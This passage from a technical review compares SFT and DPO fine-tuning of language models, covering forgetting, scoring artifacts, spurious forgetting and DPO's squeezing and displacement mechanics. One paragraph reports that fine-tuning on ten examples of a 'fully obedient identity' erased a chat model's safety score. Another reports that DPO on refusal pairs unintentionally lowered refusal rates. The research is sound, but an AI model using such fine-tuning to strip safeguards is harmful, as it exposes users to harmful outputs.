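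A higher learning rate can increase forgetting. When Thede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, SFT at higher rates improved legal performance but weakened other abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports the same trade-off for SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that lowering the rate alone makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less.

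But the fivefold difference in peak learning rate overstates how much more SFT could change the weights. The SFT rate fell during training to a quarter of its peak and averaged about 6 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO kept its lower rate through twice as many examples. If the batch sizes were similar, as Thede and colleagues report, the sum of the learning rates over all updates was only about 1.5 times as high for SFT as for DPO. That sum roughly indicates how far the weights can move, because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

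The check with matched learning rates is stronger evidence because the gap between the two methods remained. The different rates in the main runs may have widened the gap, but they do not explain most of it.

Thede and colleagues attribute the rest to DPO's reference model, which has no counterpart in SFT. This fits the results, but they did not test it by removing the reference model. Their DPO settings also include a parameter, RPO α, that in common implementations adds a small SFT term on the chosen answers, so these runs may not have been pure DPO.

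A preliminary test with GRPO gave an average loss of about 4% on three mid-sized models, much closer to DPO than to SFT.

### What DPO recovers after SFT

Applying DPO after SFT reduced or reversed several of the losses. In the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% after SFT to 1.7% after both stages, and coverage went from a 14.1% loss to a 4.8% gain. Mathematics and consistency over several turns recovered only partly.

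The quick recovery suggests that SFT had changed how the models answered more than what they could do. But a higher score does not prove that the old behaviour returned. Thede and colleagues note that the model might compensate superficially, for example by padding its answers. A longer answer can cover more of the expected points without being better.

The choice of reference model may also have helped. DPO after SFT usually uses the SFT checkpoint as its reference, but Thede and colleagues describe theirs as the original released model. If they kept it for the two-stage runs, DPO compared the SFT-damaged model with the undamaged one, and pairs on which SFT had weakened the original preference would have produced the strongest corrections. A pipeline that uses the SFT checkpoint as its reference might recover less.

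SFT still caused more forgetting than DPO when Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general post-training data from Tulu 3, a public collection, so the difference does not depend on specialised data. Compared with the legal mixture, the general data harmed some abilities less and others more, with no overall advantage.

### A narrow comparison on arithmetic

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods in about 240 runs, all on one code base so that software differences could not affect the results. All the models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the training problems came from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, and DPO used preference pairs built with the model's own attempts. Both methods used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and DPO used a β of 0.1.

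Li trained the models in this study on GSM8K, so only the right-hand half of the table measures forgetting. The general average covers ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, on which Li tested models of two sizes.

| Model size | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, SFT | GSM8K, DPO | General, start | General, SFT | General, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.56 | 33.97 | 33.97 | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | 31.16 | 54.36 | 49.08 | 59.30 | 59.08 | 59.24 |
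| 3B | 10.69 | 18.35 | 14.44 | – | – | – |
| 7B (LoRA) | 75.82 | 76.42 | 83.85 | 68.93 | 68.82 | 68.72 |

SFT beat DPO on GSM8K by 5.3 points at 1.5B and lost to it by 7.4 points at 7B. (The 3B scores are low mainly because the strict scoring rule rejected correct answers in the wrong format.)

On the general benchmarks, the best and worst trained methods differed by 0.47 points at 1.5B and 0.71 points at 7B. DPO finished 0.16 points ahead of SFT at 1.5B and 0.10 points behind it at 7B, differences far too small to rank the two. The largest change either method made to a single general benchmark was SFT's loss of 0.60 points on ARC-Challenge at 1.5B, which is seven questions out of 1,172.

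The reversal on GSM8K is less certain than its size suggests. Li found that the data shuffler did not use the random seed, so runs meant to be independent repeats were identical. After fixing this, Li repeated the 1.5B comparison with three seeds per method. SFT still led, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for each method. The 7B result is effectively based on one run per method.

Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, but updated all the weights of the smaller models in the table. To test whether LoRA could have caused the reversal, Li trained 3B models both ways, and SFT scored 18.04% with LoRA and 18.35% without it. This makes LoRA a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out at 7B, where Li did no full fine-tuning. Answer format also contributed, since DPO's lead at 7B shrank from 7.4 points to 4.7 under a more lenient rule for finding the final number.

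At 7B, SFT caused only a tiny general loss, but this is weak evidence that it preserves general accuracy, because it barely changed performance even on GSM8K, which improved by 0.6 points. The 1.5B result is more informative, since SFT gained 23 points on the trained task and lost only 0.22 points on the general average.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, also found that SFT and DPO gave similar results, in their case on the task being trained. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%, with one run each. Their preference pairs set the correct label against the wrong one, so DPO received almost the same information as SFT. The choice of loss may matter little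 for learning a task when the training data provide the same information.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed many variants of the DPO loss, and some might compare differently with SFT. Li trained the 1.5B model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. Some variants replace the logistic function, some adjust β during training, and others drop the reference model.

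Plain DPO averaged 49.76% on GSM8K. The best alternative, ORPO, averaged 53.89%, and the worst, SimPO, averaged 38.23%. With 19 comparisons, at least one is likely to look significant by chance, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by 19. After the correction, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring 11.54 points lower.

Li's five seeds were too few to detect the improvements of one or two points that modifying the DPO loss might bring. Individual runs of plain DPO varied by more than two points, and even ORPO's lead of 4.12 points failed the corrected test. Li also used each method's published default settings without tuning them, although Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's results depend heavily on its settings. The data therefore support a weaker claim than Li's conclusion that practitioners can safely use the original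 loss.

ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT and has no reference model. At this size, ORPO and SFT had similar scores and both beat plain DPO, so the SFT part of ORPO's loss function may explain its lead over DPO.

All of these scores are for the trained task, so they do not show which version forgets least. In the smaller comparison that included general benchmarks, SimPO had the largest average loss at both sizes, 0.29 points at 1.5B and 0.56 at 7B. If a reference model protects other abilities, SimPO should lose more, because it has no reference model. But the differences are within the noise, and SimPO differs from DPO in other ways, such as dividing each answer's log-probability by its length.

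### Why one study finds heavy forgetting and the other almost none

| | Thede and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 4B to 80B | Qwen only, 0.5B to 7B |
| SFT learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the main runs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training examples | 60,000 for SFT, 126,000 pairs for DPO | about 1,200 |
| Training material | Legal or medical data mixed with general data | Grade-school arithmetic |
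| Tests of other abilities | 28 benchmarks, including behaviour and languages | Mainly three multiple-choice benchmarks |

Both studies used the same learning rate for SFT, so it does not explain why their SFT results differ. For DPO, Li used a learning rate five times that of CapTrack's main runs but found less forgetting.

The amount of training differs far more. Li's runs lasted three rounds of 400 small batches. If each batch held one problem, as the listed configuration indicates, a model saw 1,200 examples and received 150 updates. Even with eight problems per batch, it would have seen only 9,600 examples. Thede and colleagues' SFT runs used 60,000, so their models could have moved much further from their starting weights.

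The source of the data probably also matters. GSM8K solutions are short, familiar worked answers, and Li's DPO pairs drew on text the model itself had generated. Thede and colleagues trained on case law, medical flashcards, news and code, written in many styles by other people and models. Text to which a model already assigns high probability produces smaller gradients than less probable text. Neither study varied the source and amount of data separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

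Narrow data alone does not prevent forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average. In one example, SFT raised mathematics accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the format constraints in the same prompts. Li did not test instruction following, so could have missed a similar loss.

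The tests differ in method as well as number. A model can become terse, refuse more often or lose track of a conversation without scoring lower on multiple-choice benchmarks like Li's. CapTrack has models write their answers and measures these behaviours directly. However, both studies use HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and CapTrack found losses on them for Llama and Gemma, so the difference in tests is only part of the explanation.

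An average can also hide losses on individual questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) separately counts the questions that a model got right before a training stage and wrong afterwards, and those that it got wrong before and right afterwards. Li's 1.5B model scored 62.90% on WinoGrande both before and after SFT. That could mean that no answers changed, or that equal numbers changed in each direction.

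The two studies disagree even less when only Qwen models are compared. Li used no other family, and Qwen is the family whose knowledge and reasoning stayed stable in CapTrack, even after SFT on 60,000 examples. CapTrack used a newer generation of Qwen, but the results roughly agree on the kind of ability both studies measured. Qwen's clearest weakness in CapTrack was in other languages, which Li did not test. Repeating Li's experiment on Llama or Gemma would show whether short arithmetic training is harmless in general or mainly to Qwen.

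Both studies also began with models that had already been fine-tuned by developers who have not fully disclosed their methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) warns that this makes it hard to separate the effects of new training from those of earlier alignment. SFT on outside data may partly overwrite behavior that a released assistant learned in its earlier fine-tuning, a loss that could not occur in a base model. The results therefore apply better to adapting a finished assistant than to building one with SFT.

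CapTrack is good evidence that a long SFT run on outside text makes a finished assistant lose more capability than DPO does with a similar amount of data and the same learning rate. Li's results show that SFT can teach a narrow task with almost no loss of multiple-choice accuracy, so SFT does not inherently cause heavy forgetting.

Which method loses more capability can also depend on the training settings. Kim and colleagues' DPO run on helpfulness data lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score by a relative 7.0%. They trained for three epochs at a learning rate 25 times that of CapTrack's main DPO runs. In CapTrack, SFT on legal data lowered the Llama models' knowledge and skills by 4.3%. The two losses are not strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but DPO with aggressive settings can plausibly cause a larger loss than SFT with cautious ones.

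## Has the model lost knowledge, or has its way of answering changed?

Fine-tuning can substantially change a benchmark score without changing the model's knowledge. It can also weaken abilities the benchmark doesn't test while the score stays the same.

### How the scoring rule can create or hide a loss

Li scored GSM8K answers in two ways. Strict parsing accepts the final number only in a prescribed form, while flexible extraction takes the last number in the text. Before any further training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.69% under strict parsing and 62.93% under flexible extraction. About half of its answers therefore contained the right number, but strict parsing marked them wrong.

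Even whether training seems to help depends on the rule. The table shows Li's original 3B runs, whose strict scores differ slightly from those of the reruns.

| 3B model | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |

SFT raised the score under strict parsing by 7 points and DPO raised it by 6, but under flexible extraction the scores fell by 19 and 20 points. Li treats the smaller gap between the two scores after SFT as a partial repair of the formatting, but most of the narrowing comes from the fall in the flexible score.

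Flexible extraction also produces errors. At 7B, Li's SimPO model scored 85.82% under strict parsing but only 80.97% under flexible extraction, which moved SimPO from first to fourth of five methods. One likely cause is that the model gave the correct answer and then kept writing, so the last number in the text was a different one. The same behavior could explain part of the apparent loss at 3B, but finding out how much would require reading the outputs.

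Yuan found that accuracy on the extraction task appeared to collapse because the format of the answers had changed. At the checkpoint where the reward margin was about 3, accuracy under string matching averaged 0.616 over eight seeds. When Yuan also accepted equivalent forms, such as "1" for the filing section "Item 1", the average rose to 0.988, slightly above the score before DPO. In one run, 72 of the 160 answers failed the string match, but 69 of those were equivalent forms of the correct answer.

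The short form appeared in 37% of answers at that checkpoint and in 9% by the end of training. String matching would therefore have shown scores collapsing and then recovering, although the content of the answers barely changed. Yuan wrote the more lenient rule after seeing the problem in a pilot, but finalized the rule before running six of the eight seeds.

The 30-point loss on routing is different because more lenient scoring cannot make a wrong label correct. By the end of training, 25.8% of answers gave a wrong label from the allowed list, and only 10.6% broke the format. Format changes can also cause real problems in use, since software that expects "Item 1" may fail when it receives "1".

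### Other sources of false losses and gains

Developers train assistants on conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An assistant tested without the template may continue a question instead of answering it, while a base model may never have learned what the markers mean. If a tester uses the template for only one of two checkpoints, the difference in input can therefore look like a difference in ability. Yuan checked that the template was the same throughout and that every test prompt produced identical tokens.

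Solved examples in the prompt show the model what form the answer should take, so they can remove an accuracy loss caused by formatting, as probably happened with InstructGPT's SFT model on DROP. Li gave eight solved examples to the 1.5B and 7B models but none to the 0.5B model, so some of the difference in results between those sizes may come from the prompt.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can be scored from the probabilities a model gives the option letters or from the answer it writes. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 2% as the next token and A, B and D 0.5% each, but would most likely begin its answer with "The". Scoring by option probability counts C as its answer, while a program that looks for a letter at the start of the written answer finds none. Probability scoring can therefore miss refusals and broken formats that users would notice, and scoring written answers can count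 these as a lack of knowledge. Thede and colleagues have the model write an answer and extract the chosen option with a program. If the format is wrong, another language model judges only whether the answer matches the reference.

A limit on answer length can cut off a correct solution before it reaches the final number, so a model that learns to write longer explanations may lose points without making more mistakes. Yuan's routing test limited answers to 16 tokens, but that limit cut off only 6 of the 251 malformed answers at the checkpoint with the most format errors, far too few to explain the loss.

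**Refusals and shorter answers.** Accuracy tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 10% of questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly, it scores 72%. Thede and colleagues therefore measure separately how often models refuse harmless GSM8K problems. Shorter answers can raise or lower scores, because they tend to cover fewer of the points in a reference answer but make fewer claims that could be false. CapTrack's hallucination rate is the share of claims without support, so an answer with a single supported claim gets a perfect score.

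### When a stable average hides a loss

After legal training, CapTrack's 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only MMLU-Pro would have missed the loss. A broad average could also hide it, because a 16.4% fall in one of 20 equally weighted scores lowers their average by only 0.8%.

Thede and colleagues found that models with almost no average change often had large losses in robustness, default behaviour or consistency over several turns. Changes in different abilities were weakly related, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21, so one benchmark is a poor substitute for the rest.

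The multilingual loss may partly reflect a change in how the models answer. The score combines word problems in ten languages with reading comprehension in six. The word problems are translated from GSM8K, and the Qwen models' math scores stayed stable in English. This suggests that the models can still do the arithmetic but became worse at understanding or answering in other languages.

### Rescoring, new prompts and repeated sampling

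The test that takes the least compute is to rescore saved outputs with a rule that accepts equivalent answers, because the model does not have to run again. If the loss disappears, the model changed its answer format and probably kept its knowledge. Testers also need to rescore the starting checkpoint with the new rule and read some of the answers that the old and new rules score differently.

Changing the prompt can reveal knowledge that never appeared in the saved answers. Zhang and colleagues' structured prompt for medical codes narrowed the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and it closed a 26.8-point gap between the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. However, the questions were multiple choice, so a model could rule out some wrong options by knowing only a code's general category.

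A better prompt can also help the comparison model. On PopQA, where models write their own answers, structured prompting raised the instruction-tuned Kimi-K2 from 50.7% to 56.6%. The reasoning version improved more, so the gap between them grew from 7.3 to 8.6 points. A test for forgetting should therefore try every prompt on the model both before and after training.

Sampling many answers shows whether a model can sometimes produce an answer it usually misses. When Zhang and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Kimi-K2.5 about the medical codes directly, it was wrong in all three runs on 29% of questions. With the structured prompt, that share fell to 6%. On a multiple-choice test, one correct answer among several samples is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, since three random guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. It is stronger evidence when the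 model has to write an uncommon name itself.

### Spurious forgetting

Brief retraining is a more direct test of whether knowledge survives. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

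Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model had kept the facts by retraining it for one epoch on half of the original questions and testing it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the checkpoint at the end of training. The model must have kept the tested facts, because the retraining data did not contain them and one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's.

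The evidence from ordinary assistants is weaker. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 100% to 0% after fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and training on ten refusals of harmful requests restored the score to about 99%. But the score measures only whether the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight tasks in sequence, its accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes dropped to zero and rebounded while it learned later ones. This shows that training on other data can restore performance, but the tasks may share knowledge or skills, so the later ones may have retaught what the model had lost.

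Preventing the drop in accuracy was harder than reversing it. Freezing the model's bottom layers while it learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. But in a test that edited facts in an assistant, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%.

### Why hidden facts can return

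Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can regain recall of old facts without retraining on old examples. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

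Their explanation separates a change shared by all the old facts from changes specific to each one:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here z_a(t) is the set of logits for old fact a after t training steps. The shared change c(t) is the average over all A facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and v_a(t) is the rest. Suppose the model scores Boston at 5, Lyon at 4 and Osaka at 3 for an old question whose correct answer is Boston. If the shared change adds 3 to Osaka, the model answers Osaka but still ranks Boston above Lyon. When Palit and colleagues subtracted c(t), the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

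The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that fixes the size of each internal representation. As the shared change grows, the details that distinguish one fact from another shrink. At first this helps the model learn, because its guesses about the new people are wrong. Once it has learned their individual answers, the shared change interferes with those answers, and further training reverses it. The changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

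Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Old facts faded and then came back when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but not when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared change remains useful and training never reverses it.

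Even then, most of the lost facts were still in the model. Removing the largest single component of the update to each weight matrix restored most of them, while removing a random component of the same size did not. This evidence comes from one small pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways.

### What successful recovery proves

A model's recovery proves that it kept the knowledge only if the recovery step could not have taught it. Retraining is therefore a better test for isolated facts than for skills. Training on half of GSM8K teaches methods that help with the other half, so the model could be relearning the skill. A fairer test would give the same brief training to the damaged model, the starting checkpoint, and a similar model that never had the skill. If the damaged model improves much faster than the unskilled one, some of the skill probably survived.

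Recovery does not prove that nothing was lost. Zheng and colleagues recovered only 96% at the end of training, and Palit and colleagues found a slow decline in addition to the temporary collapse. A model that needs a special prompt or more training to produce an answer is also less useful to someone who asks an ordinary question.

A model that fails to recover knowledge after further training may still have it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts, then tested it on different, common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Recall of the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1% when the training used GRPO, but only to 0.96% when it used SFT. With SFT alone, almost all of the common facts would have seemed to be missing.

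*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that 50 to 100 examples and one to three epochs are often enough to reverse spurious forgetting, while true forgetting requires extensive retraining on full datasets. This helps estimate how much training a repair will need, but the OLMo 2 result shows that knowledge can survive even when further training does not bring it back.

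Zheng et al. and Palit et al. caused forgetting by training models to predict given text, as SFT does. Their results therefore apply less directly to DPO, which also lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to chosen ones.

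## How can the DPO loss harm answers it was not trained on?

SFT raises the probability of its example answers. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, and the probability they lose has to go to other text. The DPO loss does not determine which text gains it, so answers that appear in no preference pair can become more or less likely.

### The gradient, term by term

For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin. The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the trained model's two log-probabilities, and its gradient is β times the difference between their gradients. The chain rule combines the two steps:

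$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla g_\theta(y_w)-\nabla g_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Here g_θ(y) is an answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model. Because the reference never changes, this gain has the same gradient as the answer's log-probability under the trained model. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets acts as an SFT update on the chosen answer, and the second acts as a reversed SFT update on the rejected answer. The factor βσ(−m) scales both. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without the σ(−m) weighting.

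β appears in this factor twice, once in front and once inside m. At the start of training, the factor is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. By the time the chosen answer has gained 5 more in log-probability than the rejected one, both factors are about 0.038. At a gap of 25, they are 0.0076 and 0.000002. A larger β therefore gives stronger updates at first, but they fade much sooner.

DPO's updates can shrink while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the rejected answer's log-probability is 3 higher than the chosen answer's under the reference model, and training has narrowed that gap to 1. With β = 1, the update's weight, σ(−m), has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction." The paper's example uses an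 unusually large β, and at β = 0.1 the weight would still be 0.45, but log-probabilities of whole answers often differ by far more than 2. After DPO, the paper's Llama-3-8B model gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 55.9% of held-out pairs.

Their modified loss, HyPO, keeps the updates strong on such pairs and raised that share to 60.4%. In their main experiments, HyPO improved chat scores, but GSM8K accuracy ended below the starting checkpoint's in all four models and below plain DPO's in three. Those runs also used a different reference model and required a larger margin, so the stronger updates may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

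### Why both answers can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' gains in log-probability, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it "likelihood displacement" when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. They consider it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

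Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, gave a theoretical reason to expect the rejected answer's probability to change more than the chosen answer's. They divided each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, calling the ratio x₁ for the chosen answer and x₂ for the rejected one. The slope of the loss in x₁ is x₂/x₁ times its slope in x₂, in magnitude. If the chosen answer's probability has doubled and the rejected answer's has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁.

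This result depends on the choice of variables, because the two slopes are equal when measured in log-probabilities. The analysis also assumes that the chosen answer's probability rises, so it cannot explain why that probability would fall. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments.

The average gain of the chosen answers can rise, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained on pairs whose two answers differed enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another argument, that a fall is inevitable because the average gain is the negative of a KL divergence and so cannot be above zero. This is true of an average over answers drawn from the reference model. If the reference gives two answers 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average gain is 0.5 × log 1.8 + 0.5 × log 0.2, or −0.51. But the argument does not apply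 to the chosen answers in a preference dataset, because they are a selected sample.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for text that gains probability when DPO makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and other text such as random sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO, although rephrasings of the chosen answer fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one.

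The probability had moved to the tokens that were already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the "squeezing effect." At each position in a chosen answer, they recorded the model's most likely next token. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves from −130 to −90. Most DPO runs use far fewer than eight epochs, so the shift in an ordinary run is probably smaller.

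The effect comes from softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. It gives token i the probability p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the token's logit. Suppose an update does nothing but lower the log-probability of a rejected token B. One gradient step of size 1 changes the logits to

$$z' = z + p - e_B,$$

where p is the list of current probabilities and e_B is 1 for B and 0 for every other token. B's logit falls by 1 − p_B, and every other logit rises by that token's own probability. The most likely token therefore gets the largest rise.

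The table shows what happens to an acceptable token A in one such step. In the first case, one favourite token C has most of the remaining probability. In the second, 17 tokens share it equally.

| Token | One favourite, before | One favourite, after | 17 others, before | 17 others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (acceptable) | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| B (rejected) | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
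| C, or the 17 others together | 0.850 | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.873 |

With a single favourite, A's logit rises by 0.10, but C's rises by 0.85, so A loses almost half its probability. If the step had only lowered B's logit, A's probability would have risen slightly, to 0.103. A step of size 1 is much larger than a real update, but smaller steps move A in the same direction in both cases.

For a small step, a token other than the rejected token B gains probability only if its current probability is above Σp_j² − p_B. This threshold is 0.685 when C is the only favourite, so only C gains, and 0.005 when 17 tokens are equally likely, so all of them gain. The threshold is high when the model's probability is concentrated on a few tokens and B is already unlikely. If B were the favourite, at 0.85, the threshold would be negative and every other token would gain.

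Ren and Sutherland use the same reasoning to explain why on-policy data often works better. A model usually gives its own samples a higher probability than text from people or other models, so using them as rejected answers causes less squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that process images and text. In these models, squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is easy to rule out, because σ(−m) often does not shrink enough to suppress the update.

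In the softmax example, the step does not change the order of the tokens other than B. A model that always picks its most likely token would still pick C, whether C is right or wrong, so squeezing at one position cannot by itself explain a lower score on a test that decodes this way. Squeezing can reduce the variety of sampled answers, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links it to models that repeat the same phrases. It can also affect other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

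To test their explanation, Ren and Sutherland made the rejected answers more likely before DPO began. They gave one model SFT on only the chosen answers and another SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then trained both models with the same DPO recipe. Squeezing was weaker in the model trained on both kinds of answers. Its answers won 47% of comparisons before DPO, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, they won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. These comparisons measure answer quality, not general accuracy. Ren and Sutherland also confirmed that longer SFT on the chosen answers makes the probability of those answers fall more during DPO.

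### Displacement when both answers share a context

The softmax example applies only after the chosen and rejected answers have diverged. The model predicts the first differing token of both answers from the same context. If A is the chosen token and B the rejected one, the update for A changes the logits by e_A − p, and the update for B changes them by p − e_B. The sum is e_A − e_B, so the logits of all other tokens stay the same. With the same starting probabilities, where one token is the favourite, A rises from 0.10 to 0.24.

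The cancellation depends on each logit being able to change independently, which is not true in a real network. The network converts the context into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list of the same length, called the unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. When training changes the hidden embedding to favour A over B, it also changes the logits of all other tokens.

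Razin and colleagues showed that this is enough to cause displacement. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. The models first had one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

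| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Before | Lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
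| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The probability moved to variants of the right answer when the two answers had opposite meanings, but some of it moved to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings. Even a shift to a variant of the right answer could lower the score on a benchmark that accepts only one spelling.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the unembeddings are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number roughly represents agreement. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). The subtraction removes the negative meaning that the two words share. A step of half that length changes the logit of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No",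 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", "No" falls to 0.75 and "Yes" rises to 0.24, although the logit gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended. In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which directly raises the logit of "No" somewhat.

For longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two answers are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

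$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w, H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings the model uses to predict each token of the chosen answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. A higher score means the model's representations of the two answers are more similar.

To test the CHES score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with low, medium or high scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made it rise. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers, so part of the score's success may come from length.

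### From lost probability to changed behaviour

Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two assistants to refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and marked refusals as better. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

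In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. The pairs were on-policy, which should have limited squeezing. On-policy data therefore does not prevent displacement, and may encourage it when a model's samples are nearly all alike.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again above that. Training on answers from a varied set of other models also avoided displacement.

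Refusal is a learned behaviour, so these results do not show that displacement erases knowledge or reasoning. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. The claim that it causes the accuracy losses on general benchmarks is still an inference from the mechanism.

### Changing β

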